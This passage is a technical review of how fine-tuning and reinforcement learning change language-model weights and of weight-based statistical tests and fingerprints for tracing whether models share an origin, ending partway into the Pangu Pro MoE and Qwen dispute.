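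The high cosines depend on neurons and heads being in the same order in both models. Wang randomly reordered the feed-forward neurons in one block of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which changed the block's output only by rounding error. The average cosine between the block's feed-forward matrices and those of the instruct version fell from about 1 to 0.002. Shuffling the heads in one block of each of three models reduced the attention cosines to between 0.07 and 0.15. Instruction tuning had therefore left the neurons and heads in their original order.

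### Is Qwen2.5-Coder independently trained?

The conference abstract of *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* contrasts these pairs with "independently trained variants" such as Qwen2.5-Coder, whose cosine with the general Qwen2.5 model is about 0.64. "Independently trained" can't be right, because two unrelated matrices with ten million entries each would typically have a cosine of about 0.0003. A cosine of 0.64 is strong evidence that the two models share a starting point.

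Wang corrects the abstract in the paper's main text, citing Qwen's technical report to explain that the developers initialised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from the Qwen2.5-7B base model and trained it further on a large amount of code. Three other Qwen models with continued pre-training had cosines between 0.53 and 0.75 with their base models. The contrast is therefore between two kinds of further training, and continued pre-training changed the weights much more than instruction tuning did.

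For Coder-7B, Wang gives a relative change of 0.83 and the cosine of 0.64. If both figures described a single matrix, the new weights would be about 0.6 times the old weights plus a perpendicular part 0.73 times as long as the old weights. Further training would then have shrunk the original pattern by about 40% as well as adding something new. Weight decay could explain some of the shrinkage.

Wang's distances for the other three models are harder to use. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B has a cosine of 0.70 and a reported distance of 0.36, but for a single matrix, that cosine implies a distance of at least 0.71. The reported distance is probably smaller because Wang divides by the combined length of both matrices, as in the test with shuffled heads.

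### Why some DOCS scores are much lower

Min and Wang used DOCS to compare the base and instruct versions of models from the Yi-1.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families. Every matrix scored above 0.7, far above chance. The scores followed similar trends within three pairs of matrices: up and down, query and key, and value and output.

Min and Wang suggest that the matrices in each pair have similar functions. Training could also produce the pairs mechanically, because each matrix appears in the other's gradient. For example, the query matrix affects the loss only through dot products with the keys, so the same errors tend to change both the query and key matrices.

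A score close to 0.7 would be surprisingly low for a fine-tuned model. If every vector changed by the same relative amount r, at right angles to its original direction, a cosine of 0.7 would require a change about as large as the vector itself (r = 1.02). Wang's figure for Llama-3.1-8B corresponds to a cosine of 0.999. The lowest DOCS scores may come from a model that changed more, possibly Yi-1.5, which Wang did not measure. Two features of DOCS could also lower the score.

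First, DOCS counts every vector equally, whereas the cosine of a whole matrix depends mostly on the longest vectors. Suppose that 10% of a matrix's vectors are a tenth as long as the rest, and that fine-tuning replaces them with unrelated vectors of the same length. Those vectors no longer have a match, but the relative change in the matrix is only 0.047, about what Wang measured in Llama-3.1-8B, and the cosine of the whole matrix is still 0.999.

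The other feature is the Gumbel fit, whose long right tail can accommodate a few unusually high values but not a few low ones. This suits comparisons between two different layers, where most best matches are low. Between a base model and its instruct version, most best matches should be close to 1, and any exceptions should be lower. Fitting those exceptions widens the curve and shifts its peak to a lower value. The next table shows the size of this effect if the unmatched vectors score 0.06, the chance level, and the rest are unchanged.

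| Vectors without a match | Average best match | Gumbel location (DOCS) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.74 |

A DOCS score of 0.74 is therefore possible even if 90% of the vectors are exactly the same. This doesn't show that Llama or Gemma has such unchanged vectors. Because positions correspond between the base and fine-tuned models, one could check by computing the cosine of each vector with its base-model version, without searching for best matches.

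### How many weights change

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, while reinforcement learning rewards good answers, which the model itself produces in many methods. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after each kind of training, counting a weight as unchanged if it moved by at most 0.00001. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

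The training data seems to matter more than the training method. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on correct answers it had generated itself, about 91% of the weights stayed the same, even though the training was supervised. DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, left only 7% to 8% of the weights unchanged when the answers were unlike what the model would write. A common penalty for drifting from the original model made almost no difference (69.8% unchanged with it, 68.8% without).

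Training may have updated even the weights that appear unchanged. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values differ by 0.4% to 0.8%. Near 0.02, the values are 0.00012 apart, so a weight has to move by about 0.00006 before the stored number changes. At their learning rate of 0.000001 per step, this takes about 60 steps in the same direction. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

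They also object to the fixed tolerance of 0.00001, because it treats 0.000001 and 0.000002 as equal although bfloat16 stores them as different numbers. In the results of Mukherjee and colleagues, reducing the tolerance to 0.00000001 lowers the share of unchanged weights from 96.0% to 71.8% in one model, but only from 68.5% to 68.1% in another.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether each weight's stored number was the same before and after training. They found that 36% to 92% of weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 19% after supervised fine-tuning. The difference between the two kinds of training is therefore robust, but it is a difference in the size of the changes and doesn't mean that training never touched some weights.

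Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated two training runs while freezing every weight that the original run had left unchanged. The new models did at least as well on average as the originals, and over 90% of their weights were equal to the originals'. With a tolerance of 0.0001, all of them were equal. The match at this tolerance is weak evidence, because at their learning rate of 0.0000005 a weight needs about 200 steps in the same direction to move that far. Many of the starting model's weights, before this training, might also be within 0.0001 of the original runs' final weights.

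### The rank and direction of the update

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes W and trains only two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + (α/k) BA

Here k is the rank, the number of independent directions the update can use, and α sets the update's scale. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank of 16 reduces the number of trained weights from 16.8 million to 131,072.

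Full fine-tuning rarely produces an update of such low rank. Mukherjee and colleagues found that updates from reinforcement learning had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. However, exact rank is a strict measure, because rounding alone adds tiny changes in every direction. Wang instead counted the directions needed to reproduce the update with an error of at most 5% of its length. For three Qwen2.5 models, storing this approximation would take about 1.2 times as much space as the original block, which for a square matrix means a rank of about 60% of the maximum. A looser criterion gives a lower rank. According to *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that explaining 90% of the variance of a full update takes 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter.

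#### Intruder dimensions

A low-rank update can look small when measured by relative change or cosine similarity and still change a matrix's most important directions. The singular value decomposition pairs each singular value of a matrix with an input and an output direction, called singular vectors. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1 has a Frobenius norm of about 4,096, but its largest singular value is only about 128. If a rank-one update adds a new direction with a singular value of 128, the relative change is about 0.03 and the cosine similarity between the original and updated matrices is about 0.9995. But the new direction becomes the matrix's strongest, with a singular value of about 160.

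Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, call such directions intruder dimensions. They compared each of the ten strongest singular vectors of a fine-tuned matrix with all the singular vectors of the original matrix, and counted it as an intruder if its highest cosine with any of them was below a chosen threshold. An intruder can still be a combination of the original singular vectors, because an even mixture of 4,096 directions has a cosine of only 0.016 with each.

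The study covered RoBERTa-base, a small model for classifying text, fine-tuned on six tasks, and Llama models fine-tuned on code, mathematics or instructions. LLaMA2-7B had intruder dimensions after LoRA fine-tuning at ranks up to at least 256. Full fine-tuning produced almost none, even with thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9. On mathematics, LoRA with a rank of 2,048 behaved like full fine-tuning, so the low rank seems to be part of the cause.

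Intruder dimensions affect a model's behaviour. When Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the singular values of these dimensions after training, the models became much better again at predicting text like their pre-training data and lost little performance on the new task. Even so, models trained with LoRA usually forgot less overall than fully fine-tuned ones.

#### Rotation and scaling

He and Cao (2025), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, describe two changes that post-training makes to the singular value decomposition of a model's weights. The singular values grow or shrink by nearly the same factor across layers, and the left and right singular vectors rotate in highly consistent ways. They link the scaling to how sharply the model concentrates on particular options, and the rotation to what it has learned. Cosine similarity can't detect the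 scaling.

Some coordinated rotation of the left and right singular vectors would appear even after training that hardly altered the matrix. If two singular values are equal, rotating their two left singular vectors and their two right singular vectors by the same angle leaves the matrix unchanged. If the values are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can produce a large matching rotation.

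Zhu and colleagues also found that in Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning barely altered the singular values or rotated the leading singular vectors, while supervised fine-tuning did both much more. But their theorem limits the rotation by the size of the update, so a smaller update would be expected to rotate the vectors less, whatever its direction. To show that reinforcement learning tends to change the weights in different directions, one would have to compare updates of equal size.

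Their second kind of evidence concerns individual weights. They rebuilt each matrix from its strongest singular directions and called the largest entries principal weights. Reinforcement learning changed the stored values of these weights less often than chance would predict. However, principal weights tend to be large, and bfloat16 hides bigger changes in large weights than in small ones. Their training experiment partly avoids this problem. When they allowed only the principal weights to change, the model learned worst of all the variants they tried. Training only the non-principal weights and the smallest weights, which together make up about 70% of the total, closely followed normal training.

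### Attention and feed-forward matrices

The studies that report attention and feed-forward layers separately find only small differences between them. Mukherjee and colleagues found similar shares of unchanged weights in all the attention and feed-forward matrices of two models, and almost no changes in the normalisation layers. Wang compared the base and fine-tuned weights in one block of Qwen2.5-7B and found cosines between 0.9997 and 1.0000 for every tensor. In Gemma-2-2B, the lowest cosine in the earlier blocks was 0.9978, for a feed-forward down matrix, and the lowest in the later blocks was 0.9974, for an attention key matrix.

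Zhu and colleagues tested whether the changes also fall in the same places. They took five models that different developers had trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using different data and methods of reinforcement learning. For each pair of models, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in at least one. These are the averages for block 13, with the values expected if each model's changes fell at random:

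| Matrix | Overlap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Key | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Value | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Attention output | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Gate | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Up | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Down | 0.59 | 0.45 |

The overlap exceeds chance by 0.13 to 0.18 everywhere. The excess is largest for the attention output matrix, but the differences are slight and come from one block of one model family.

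The changes also form stripes along the heads' parameter vectors, which are rows in the query, key and value matrices and columns in the attention output matrix. Reinforcement learning thus tends to change some vectors in a head much more than others. Averaging the changes over the whole matrix hides this difference.

To test whether the pretrained weights determine these locations, Zhu and colleagues applied function-preserving changes to two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base before training. They rotated the value and output matrices in both layers and shuffled the heads in one of them. The overlap with an ordinary training run fell to chance in those two layers and stayed high in the others. They conclude that the geometry of the pretrained weights steers the updates. But the result for the shuffled heads has a simpler explanation. Training may change the same heads as before in their new positions,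 and a comparison by position would miss that agreement unless one first undoes the shuffle.

### Changes at different depths

*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) measured how much fine-tuning changes each layer's activations, using 240 training runs on 15 models with 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In every ordinary run except one, the change was concentrated in the layers near the output.

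The weight changes are not similarly concentrated. In Wang's comparison, the relative change was between 0.10 and 0.12 in every block of Llama-3.2-3B, and between 0.04 and 0.05 in every block of Llama-3.1-8B. Mukherjee and colleagues found similar shares of unchanged weights in nearly all layers. Billa studied different models, but the contrast makes sense because a late layer receives a residual stream that all the earlier layers have already altered. Its activations can therefore change a great deal even if its own weights change no more than those of earlier layers.

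Billa tested whether unequal weight changes across layers explain the concentration near the output by giving every layer the same relative weight change after each training step. In models with 125 to 350 million parameters, the concentration remained in BERT, OPT and GPT-2 for all the training objectives tested. In Pythia and CodeGen, where attention and feed-forward layers run in parallel rather than in sequence, it remained only for next-token prediction. At 1.3 to 1.4 billion parameters, it remained in both designs for next-token prediction. Unequal weight changes therefore explain the concentration in some models but not in others.

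The results for Gemma-2-2B are less clear. Wang reports that the relative change was largest in the middle blocks, at about 0.06, and fell to 0.022 near the end. Smaller changes should have produced higher cosines near the end, but the cosines were lower there. Rounding may be responsible. Wang mentions checking the cosines in a 16-bit format, which can only represent steps of about 0.0005 near 1, and the average cosines of the earlier and later blocks differ by 0.0004.

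### Do the neurons with the largest activation changes have the largest weight changes?

A neuron can behave differently after fine-tuning because its own weights changed or because its input did. If the input vector goes from U to U + ΔU and the stream from x to x + Δx, the dot product changes by

ΔU·x + U·Δx + ΔU·Δx

Only the first term is purely an effect of the neuron's own weights. The second term can be large even when fine-tuning did not change those weights.

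*AutoDiff* (Woo, 2025), a master's-level engineering project at MIT, presents a tool that runs two versions of a model and finds the feed-forward neurons whose activations differ most. It groups these neurons and links them to changes in behaviour. In GPT-2 small, the tool found changes that Woo had deliberately inserted. In Llama-3.1-8B, it found neurons whose activation changes matched the topics on which adapted versions had become better or worse.

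This ranking combines all three terms, so a high rank doesn't show that a neuron's weights changed. Billa's results suggest that it would often disagree with a ranking by weight change, especially in late layers, where changes in the stream have accumulated. One could separate the causes by running the fine-tuned neuron on the base model's stream, which removes every term with Δx, and comparing the result with the full difference. Ranking the neurons by ‖ΔU‖/‖U‖ would show whether AutoDiff selects those whose weights changed most.

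The two rankings can disagree even when the stream doesn't change. For example, an input vector of length 1 and a stream vector of length 10 with a cosine of 0.05 between them have a dot product of 0.5. Changing the input vector by 5% of its length in the direction of the stream vector doubles the dot product, but the cosine between the old and new input vectors is still 0.999. A larger change at right angles to the stream vector would leave the dot product for that token unchanged.

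### Small weight changes with large effects

The most direct evidence comes from putting base weights back into an instruct model. Wang replaced all 32 blocks of the instruct version of Mistral-7B with those of the base model, leaving the embeddings, final normalisation and output matrix unchanged. The relative difference between the blocks is 0.006. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 59.3% to 51.7%, while the MMLU score hardly changed. On 12 test prompts, none of the outputs was identical to the original, and the model tended to continue the text instead of following the instruction. This is a small sample, but the shift in style is what one would expect from restoring a base model. Most of what makes this model follow instructions therefore seems to lie in a change that lowers the cosine similarity between the weights by about 0.00002.

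In Llama-3.2-1B, Wang gradually replaced the weights of one instruct block at a time with the base weights. For most blocks the prediction loss on Wikipedia text stayed flat, but for the last block it rose by up to 2.76 nats, which multiplies the perplexity by about 16. This happened even though every block in the model has a cosine of at least 0.990 with its base version. The base model would not predict ordinary text this badly, so the cause is probably a mismatch between the restored block and the output layers around it. In the four larger models Wang tested the same way, no block raised the loss by more than 0.0062 nats.

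Wang also found that models with larger relative weight changes gained more on MMLU from instruction tuning, with a correlation of 0.82 across the eight pairs. This can't be a general rule, because Mistral's MMLU score hardly depends on the instruct blocks, although the way it answers does.

Because such small differences can matter, some researchers analyse ΔW without first comparing whole matrices. *Watch the Weights* (2025) introduces one such method for monitoring and controlling fine-tuned models. It searches the weight differences for hidden capabilities and possible risks, and does not need the fine-tuning data, which developers of open models often keep private.

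## Testing from weights whether two models share an origin

Fine-tuning leaves neurons in the order they had in the base model, while independently trained models have no common order. A shared order is therefore evidence of a shared origin. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this idea into a statistical test. (They are not the Zhu and colleagues who studied reinforcement learning updates.)

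The null hypothesis is that the two models started from separate random weights. Under this hypothesis, they can still have the same training data. Even a distilled model, which learns by imitating another model's outputs, counts as independent if it started from its own random weights.

Comparing outputs does not distinguish models that share an origin from models trained separately on the same data. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared the tokens to which 32 models gave the highest probability after each of 250 knowledge prompts. Models trained on identical data from different starting weights had an average overlap of 0.48, higher than the 0.39 between fine-tuned models and their bases.

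### Matching neurons one to one

The first test of Zhu and colleagues needs two models with the same architecture. For each feed-forward layer, it goes through these steps:

1. Compute the cosine between every up vector in model A and every up vector in the same layer of model B.
2. Pair the neurons so that each has exactly one partner and the sum of the cosines is as large as possible.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the neurons' positions in A and their partners' positions in B.
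4. Convert the correlation into a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would give a correlation at least this high.

Suppose a layer has four neurons, with these cosines:

| | B₁ | B₂ | B₃ | B₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| A₂ | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| A₃ | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| A₄ | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.85 |

B₃ is the best match for both A₂ and A₃. DOCS would use it for both, but one-to-one matching can use it only once. Pairing each neuron with the one in the same position gives the highest total, 0.95 + 0.60 + 0.90 + 0.85 = 3.30. Swapping the partners of A₂ and A₃ lowers the total to 2.70.

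The rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

where h is the number of neurons and d is the difference between a neuron's position and its partner's. Four neurons have 24 possible orders, so one can find the p-value by counting how many of them are at least as close to the original order. The first row below is the example, and the others are matchings that different cosines could have produced.

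| Partners of A₁ to A₄ | Σd² | ρ | Orders at least as close | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B₁, B₂, B₃, B₄ | 0 | 1 | 1 of 24 | 0.04 |
| B₁, B₃, B₂, B₄ | 2 | 0.8 | 4 of 24 | 0.17 |
| B₃, B₁, B₄, B₂ | 10 | 0 | 13 of 24 | 0.54 |

With four neurons, the p-value can't be below 1/24. But a layer of Llama 2 7B has 11,008 neurons, and the number of their possible orders has almost 40,000 digits. That is too many to check, so Zhu and colleagues use a standard approximation, the t-distribution. It works well for large layers, but with only four neurons it would give 0.10 instead of 0.17 for the second row.

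A layer has so many neurons that a correlation of about 0.35 in one layer is enough to give a p-value near 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic handles at full precision. A tiny p-value is very strong evidence of a common origin, but it doesn't mean that the weights are nearly the same.

### Why the p-value is exact

The p-value is based on how training works, so it needs no reference set of unrelated models. Developers draw a model's initial weights at random, without favoring any neuron, and standard training methods update every neuron by the same rule. Shuffling the neurons before training would have produced the same trained model with its neurons shuffled in the same way, so every order of A's neurons was equally likely.

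If B is independent of A, the matching between them is equally likely to produce any order. The p-value then falls below 0.01 for 1% of unrelated pairs, below 0.001 for 0.1%, and so on, even if both models learned from the same text.

Only one of the models has to satisfy the assumptions, so a developer who knows how their own model was trained can test someone else's model without trusting any claims about it. The assumptions would fail if, for example, the learning rate depended on a neuron's position in the layer. They also need some adjustment for dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, but developers of language models now rarely use it.

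A high p-value is much less informative. If someone fine-tunes a model and then reorders its neurons, the test will probably miss the shared origin because the original order is gone.

Since the order in one layer is independent of the order in the next, Zhu and colleagues can combine the layers' p-values by Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms. Two layers with p-values of 0.05 give a combined p-value of 0.017.

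The same argument can give a p-value for any other similarity score. One shuffles model A's neurons 99 times, recomputes the score each time, and sees where the original score ranks. Earlier work had found the plain distance between two models' weights unreliable because it was sometimes larger for related models than for unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues found that the distance separated related from unrelated models when they compared it with the distances for shuffled copies. With 99 shuffles, however, the p-value can't fall below 0.01, a limit the matching test doesn't have.

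### Results on 21 models

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 public models with the architecture of Llama 7B, which make 210 pairs. According to the models' documentation, 69 of these pairs are related. The test gave a p-value of practically zero for all 69, and the p-values of the other 141 were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the theory predicts. These are some of the results for Llama 2 7B:

| Compared with | Related? | p-value | Log divergence of outputs |
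|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B, first generation | no | 0.60 | −11.10 |
| Amber | no | 0.36 | −10.69 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | no | 0.36 | −8.38 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | yes | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | −10.87 |
| Code Llama 7B | yes | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | −10.62 |
| Llemma 7B | yes | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | −10.24 |

The last column compares the models' next-token predictions, and lower numbers mean greater similarity. By this measure, Code Llama, a descendant of Llama 2, is further from Llama 2 than the unrelated Amber is. Llemma, a mathematics model also descended from Llama 2, is further still. Another 750 billion tokens of training separate it from Llama 2, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 was trained on, but its neurons stayed close enough to their original order for the test to detect the shared origin.

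The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral AI model, to Llama 2 70B. Two other models with the same architecture, Llama-3.1-70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54.

To check further for false alarms, Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models on the same data, with different starting weights and a different order of examples. They applied four versions of the tests at four checkpoints. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is unremarkable for that many tests. However, the last checkpoint came after only 18 billion tokens, less than 1% of the number used to train Llama 2, so this experiment is weak evidence about fully trained models that share the same data.

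### Comparing two matchings

The first test can't compare models with different architectures, and it fails if the neurons have been reordered. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that doesn't use the original order. They run both models on the same Wikipedia text and record two numbers for each neuron and token, the dot products of the neuron's input x with its gate vector (Gⱼ·x) and its up vector (Uⱼ·x). They then match the neurons of the two models twice, once by the gate numbers and once by the up numbers, and compute the rank correlation between the two matchings.

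If neuron 5 in one model comes from neuron 80 in the other, the gate matching and the up matching should both pair 5 with 80. In unrelated models, the two matchings should be independent of each other. Reordering the neurons changes both matchings in the same way, and rotating the residual stream leaves the dot products unchanged. The models can also differ in width. To allow this flexibility, the test needs text as well as the weights.

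It also has no exact guarantee. Two independently trained models could learn the same neuron, and the gate and up matchings would then agree on it. In practice, the results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so any neurons they shared were too few or not similar enough for the test to detect. The results for all 69 related pairs were again practically zero.

The second test can detect that someone copied a layer's function even without its weights, which complicates the idea of a shared origin. Zhu and colleagues took Vicuna, a fine-tuned Llama 2, and replaced one feed-forward layer at a time with a new layer that was twice as wide and had random weights. They trained the new layer to imitate the old one's outputs on random inputs. The test still linked all 32 retrained layers to Llama 2, and the weakest result was about 10⁻²⁶. The new layers had inherited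 no weights, so imitation alone must have recreated many of the old neurons. The experiment didn't address whether the test would detect a whole model distilled this way, layer by layer.

The same effect makes the test usable on plain feed-forward layers, which have no gate vectors. Zhu and colleagues trained gated layers to imitate the first feed-forward layers of GPT-2 and of a fine-tuned version, then compared the imitations. The test gave about 10⁻⁶¹ for this pair, and 0.36 for GPT-2 and its predecessor GPT, which OpenAI trained separately.

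### Which layers became Llama 3.2

Meta has said that it made Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B, which means removing parts of it. Zhu and colleagues used the second test to find which parts Meta kept. They compared the feed-forward layer in every block of the large model with the one in every block of the small model and counted a p-value below 0.0001 as a match. The 8B and 3B models have 32 × 28 = 896 pairs of blocks, so the expected number of false matches is about 0.09. The researchers repeated this for three other pruned models, using stricter thresholds.

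| Pruned model | Blocks | Matching blocks in the original |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | all 32 except 11, 17, 23 and 29 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 1–6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21, 31 and 32 |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth | 16 | 1–15 and 32 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B | 32 | all 32 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | 24 | 23 matches, one block without a match |

The first three models come from Llama-3.1-8B, and the Sheared-LLaMA models from Llama 2 7B. The regular gaps suggest that Meta removed every sixth block in the later part of the 8B model to make the 3B model. For the 1B model, it seems to have kept the first six blocks, every third block after that, and the last two. Blocks 12, 13 and 14 of the 1B model had no match. If the spacing continued, they came from blocks 24, 27 and 30 of the 8B model, and later training changed them too much for the test to match them.

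Meta also reduced the number of neurons per layer from 14,336 to 8,192. In the first block, the neurons of the 3B model matched neurons throughout the original layer, so Meta did not simply keep the first 8,192.

StripedHyena-Nous-7B is a hybrid that took some of its layers from Mistral-7B. Here Zhu and colleagues applied the first test to individual matrices and reported values for the embedding table and the first block.

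| Matrix | p-value |
|---|---|
| Embedding | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Query | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹⁰ |
| Key | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Value | 2 × 10⁻¹¹⁴ |
| Attention output | 0.01 |
| Gate | 0.52 |
| Up | 0.72 |
| Down | 6 × 10⁻⁸⁰ |

They conclude that the models probably share the embedding and some attention matrices. But the embedding is far from an exact copy. If its rows are the 32,000 tokens of Mistral's vocabulary, its p-value corresponds to a rank correlation of only about 0.05.

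The feed-forward results look contradictory, since a copied layer should have matching gate, up and down matrices. This may be because the rows of the down matrix, as the paper writes it, are residual stream coordinates instead of neurons. The down matrix's low p-value could then mean that the two models share these coordinates, which a common embedding would explain, even if their neurons are unrelated.

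### HuRef and products of weights

Other researchers use fingerprints, summaries of a model's weights that should stay nearly the same in its descendants. Comparing two fingerprints gives a similarity score but no exact p-value, so researchers have to measure scores for models with a known history to decide what counts as high.

HuRef, from 2024, multiplies weight matrices together so that many function-preserving changes cancel out. In the notation used earlier, one of its products is

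E W_Qᵀ W_K Eᵀ

where E is the embedding table, with one row per token. The product is a table of how strongly each token would attend to each other token if their embeddings reached that layer unchanged. Two similar products use the value and output matrices and the feed-forward matrices. The score is the cosine between the two models' products.

In a comparison by Zhu and colleagues, Llama 2 7B scored between 0.99 and 1.00 with two of its fine-tuned versions, and between −0.01 and 0.13 with three independent models. The gap between the two groups is wide, but five pairs are too few to estimate an error rate.

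Zhu and colleagues' main criticism of HuRef is that its products do not cancel every change to the weights that leaves the model's function the same. After some changes of this kind, Llama 2 and its fine-tuned versions scored only 0.03 to 0.16 with the original, no better than unrelated models. Zhu and colleagues' own second test still detected the relationship. But ordinary fine-tuning doesn't make such changes, so the criticism matters mainly when someone is trying to hide a model's origin.

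### Standard deviations across layers

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, proposed a much simpler fingerprint. They compute the standard deviation of the entries in each layer's query matrix, which gives a curve with one point per layer, and do the same for the key, value and output matrices. The score is the correlation between two models' curves, averaged over the four matrix types. If the models have different numbers of layers, they stretch the shorter curve by interpolation.

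Most pairs among 12 models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, while pairs within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. Models with a documented common origin had nearly identical curves. These included Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba made by "upcycling" an ordinary model, Qwen-1.8B, into a mixture of experts. Yoon and colleagues give no error rates and warn that the method may be unreliable below a billion parameters.

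A high correlation between two models' curves is weaker evidence of a shared origin than it seems. The sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 2, 4, 8 have a correlation of 0.96 because both rise. If weight size changes smoothly with depth in most models, many unrelated models will have similar curves. Shuffling the layers can't show how high a correlation to expect by chance, because their order, unlike that of neurons, is not arbitrary.

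### Spectral fingerprints

In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) tested several fingerprints on more than 110 pairs of models in three groups: models of independent origin, models of different sizes from the same series, and models with a shared base. All the methods gave high scores to pairs with a shared base, but the standard-deviation scores of same-series pairs overlapped with those of independent pairs. HuRef couldn't compare same-series models because they have different numbers of layers.

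Their own score, Trace, separated all three groups better. To compute it, they take the square root of the sum of each matrix's squared singular values, again plot the results as a curve across the layers, and correlate the curves of two models.

Mathematically, Trace is almost the same as the earlier fingerprint. The sum of the squared singular values equals the sum of the squared entries, so for a matrix with N entries that average about zero,

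√(Σσᵢ²) = ‖W‖ ≈ √N × standard deviation

N is normally the same in every layer of a model, and constant factors don't affect a correlation, so the two methods should give nearly identical scores for any one type of matrix. The improvement probably comes from the feed-forward matrices, which Chen and colleagues include and Yoon and colleagues leave out of their main score.

It is also unclear whether separating these groups better helps detect copied weights. Models of different sizes from one series share a developer and a training recipe, but they need not share any weights (Llama 3.2 is an exception). A score that distinguishes them from independent models must partly reflect the recipe, so it could also be high for similar models that two companies trained in similar ways. Pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, for example, had an average Trace score of 0.479, between the averages for independent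 and same-series pairs.

For models with a shared base, Chen and colleagues use a second score based on the directions of the 256 strongest singular vectors. It uses the three directions in which the two models agree least. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.976 with a version fine-tuned on 10% of the Alpaca instruction dataset and 0.889 with one fine-tuned on all of it. The other methods gave at least 0.998 for both. But the score can also drop sharply when the matrix has hardly changed, if the 256th and 257th singular values are nearly equal.

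### modelDNA

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) combines four kinds of evidence in a public tool: the curves of standard deviations, the normalisation gains and biases, cosines between weights in the same positions, and singular values. The tool downloads only a sample of each model, between 100 and 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model. It always samples the same positions, so it can compare two samples number by number. A compressed copy of Mistral-7B had a cosine of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

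A formula fitted to artificial examples converts the evidence into a probability, and the tool reports a relationship only if that probability is at least 0.90. Bin Adil and Aamir consider reporting a false relationship worse than missing a real one, so the tool abstains when the evidence is only suggestive. They tested it on 13 models whose developers had documented the parent models, and on 107 unrelated pairs, and it made no errors. The lowest score for a true parent was 0.943, and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.660.

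Bin Adil and Aamir caution that the result means only that no errors occurred at this scale. If the pairs were independent trials, the true rate of false positives could still be as high as 2.8%, and the rate of missed relatives as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. But the pairs are not independent, since the same models appear in many of them. The tool failed to find the parent of SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had enlarged a 32-layer model to 48 layers. They report this case but left it out of the score because the tool doesn't yet align models of different depths.

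The tool can also estimate the recipe of a merged model, which someone made by averaging the weights of several others. Let y be the sample from the merged model, x₀ the sample from the common base, and xᵢ the samples from the possible parents. Then

y − x₀ ≈ Σᵢ βᵢ (xᵢ − x₀)

and least squares gives the shares βᵢ. Subtracting the base is essential, because the parents are nearly identical to one another before that. For Monarch-7B, whose developer had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the estimates were 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The method only considers the parents one gives it, so an incomplete list produces misleading shares.

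Bin Adil and Aamir state that neither their tool nor any other method that compares weights can detect distillation. This is right for models that learn from another model's text. However, the retrained layers in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues show that closer imitation can leave detectable traces, although that test used activations rather than weights.

### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen

The fingerprint based on standard deviations became known when Yoon and colleagues, under the name HonestAGI, used it to claim that Huawei had upcycled its mixture-of-experts model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of training it from scratch. They made the claim a few days after Huawei released the model on 30 June 2025. The correlations between the two models were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, averaging 0.927. The curves for the feed-forward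 matrices were also very similar.

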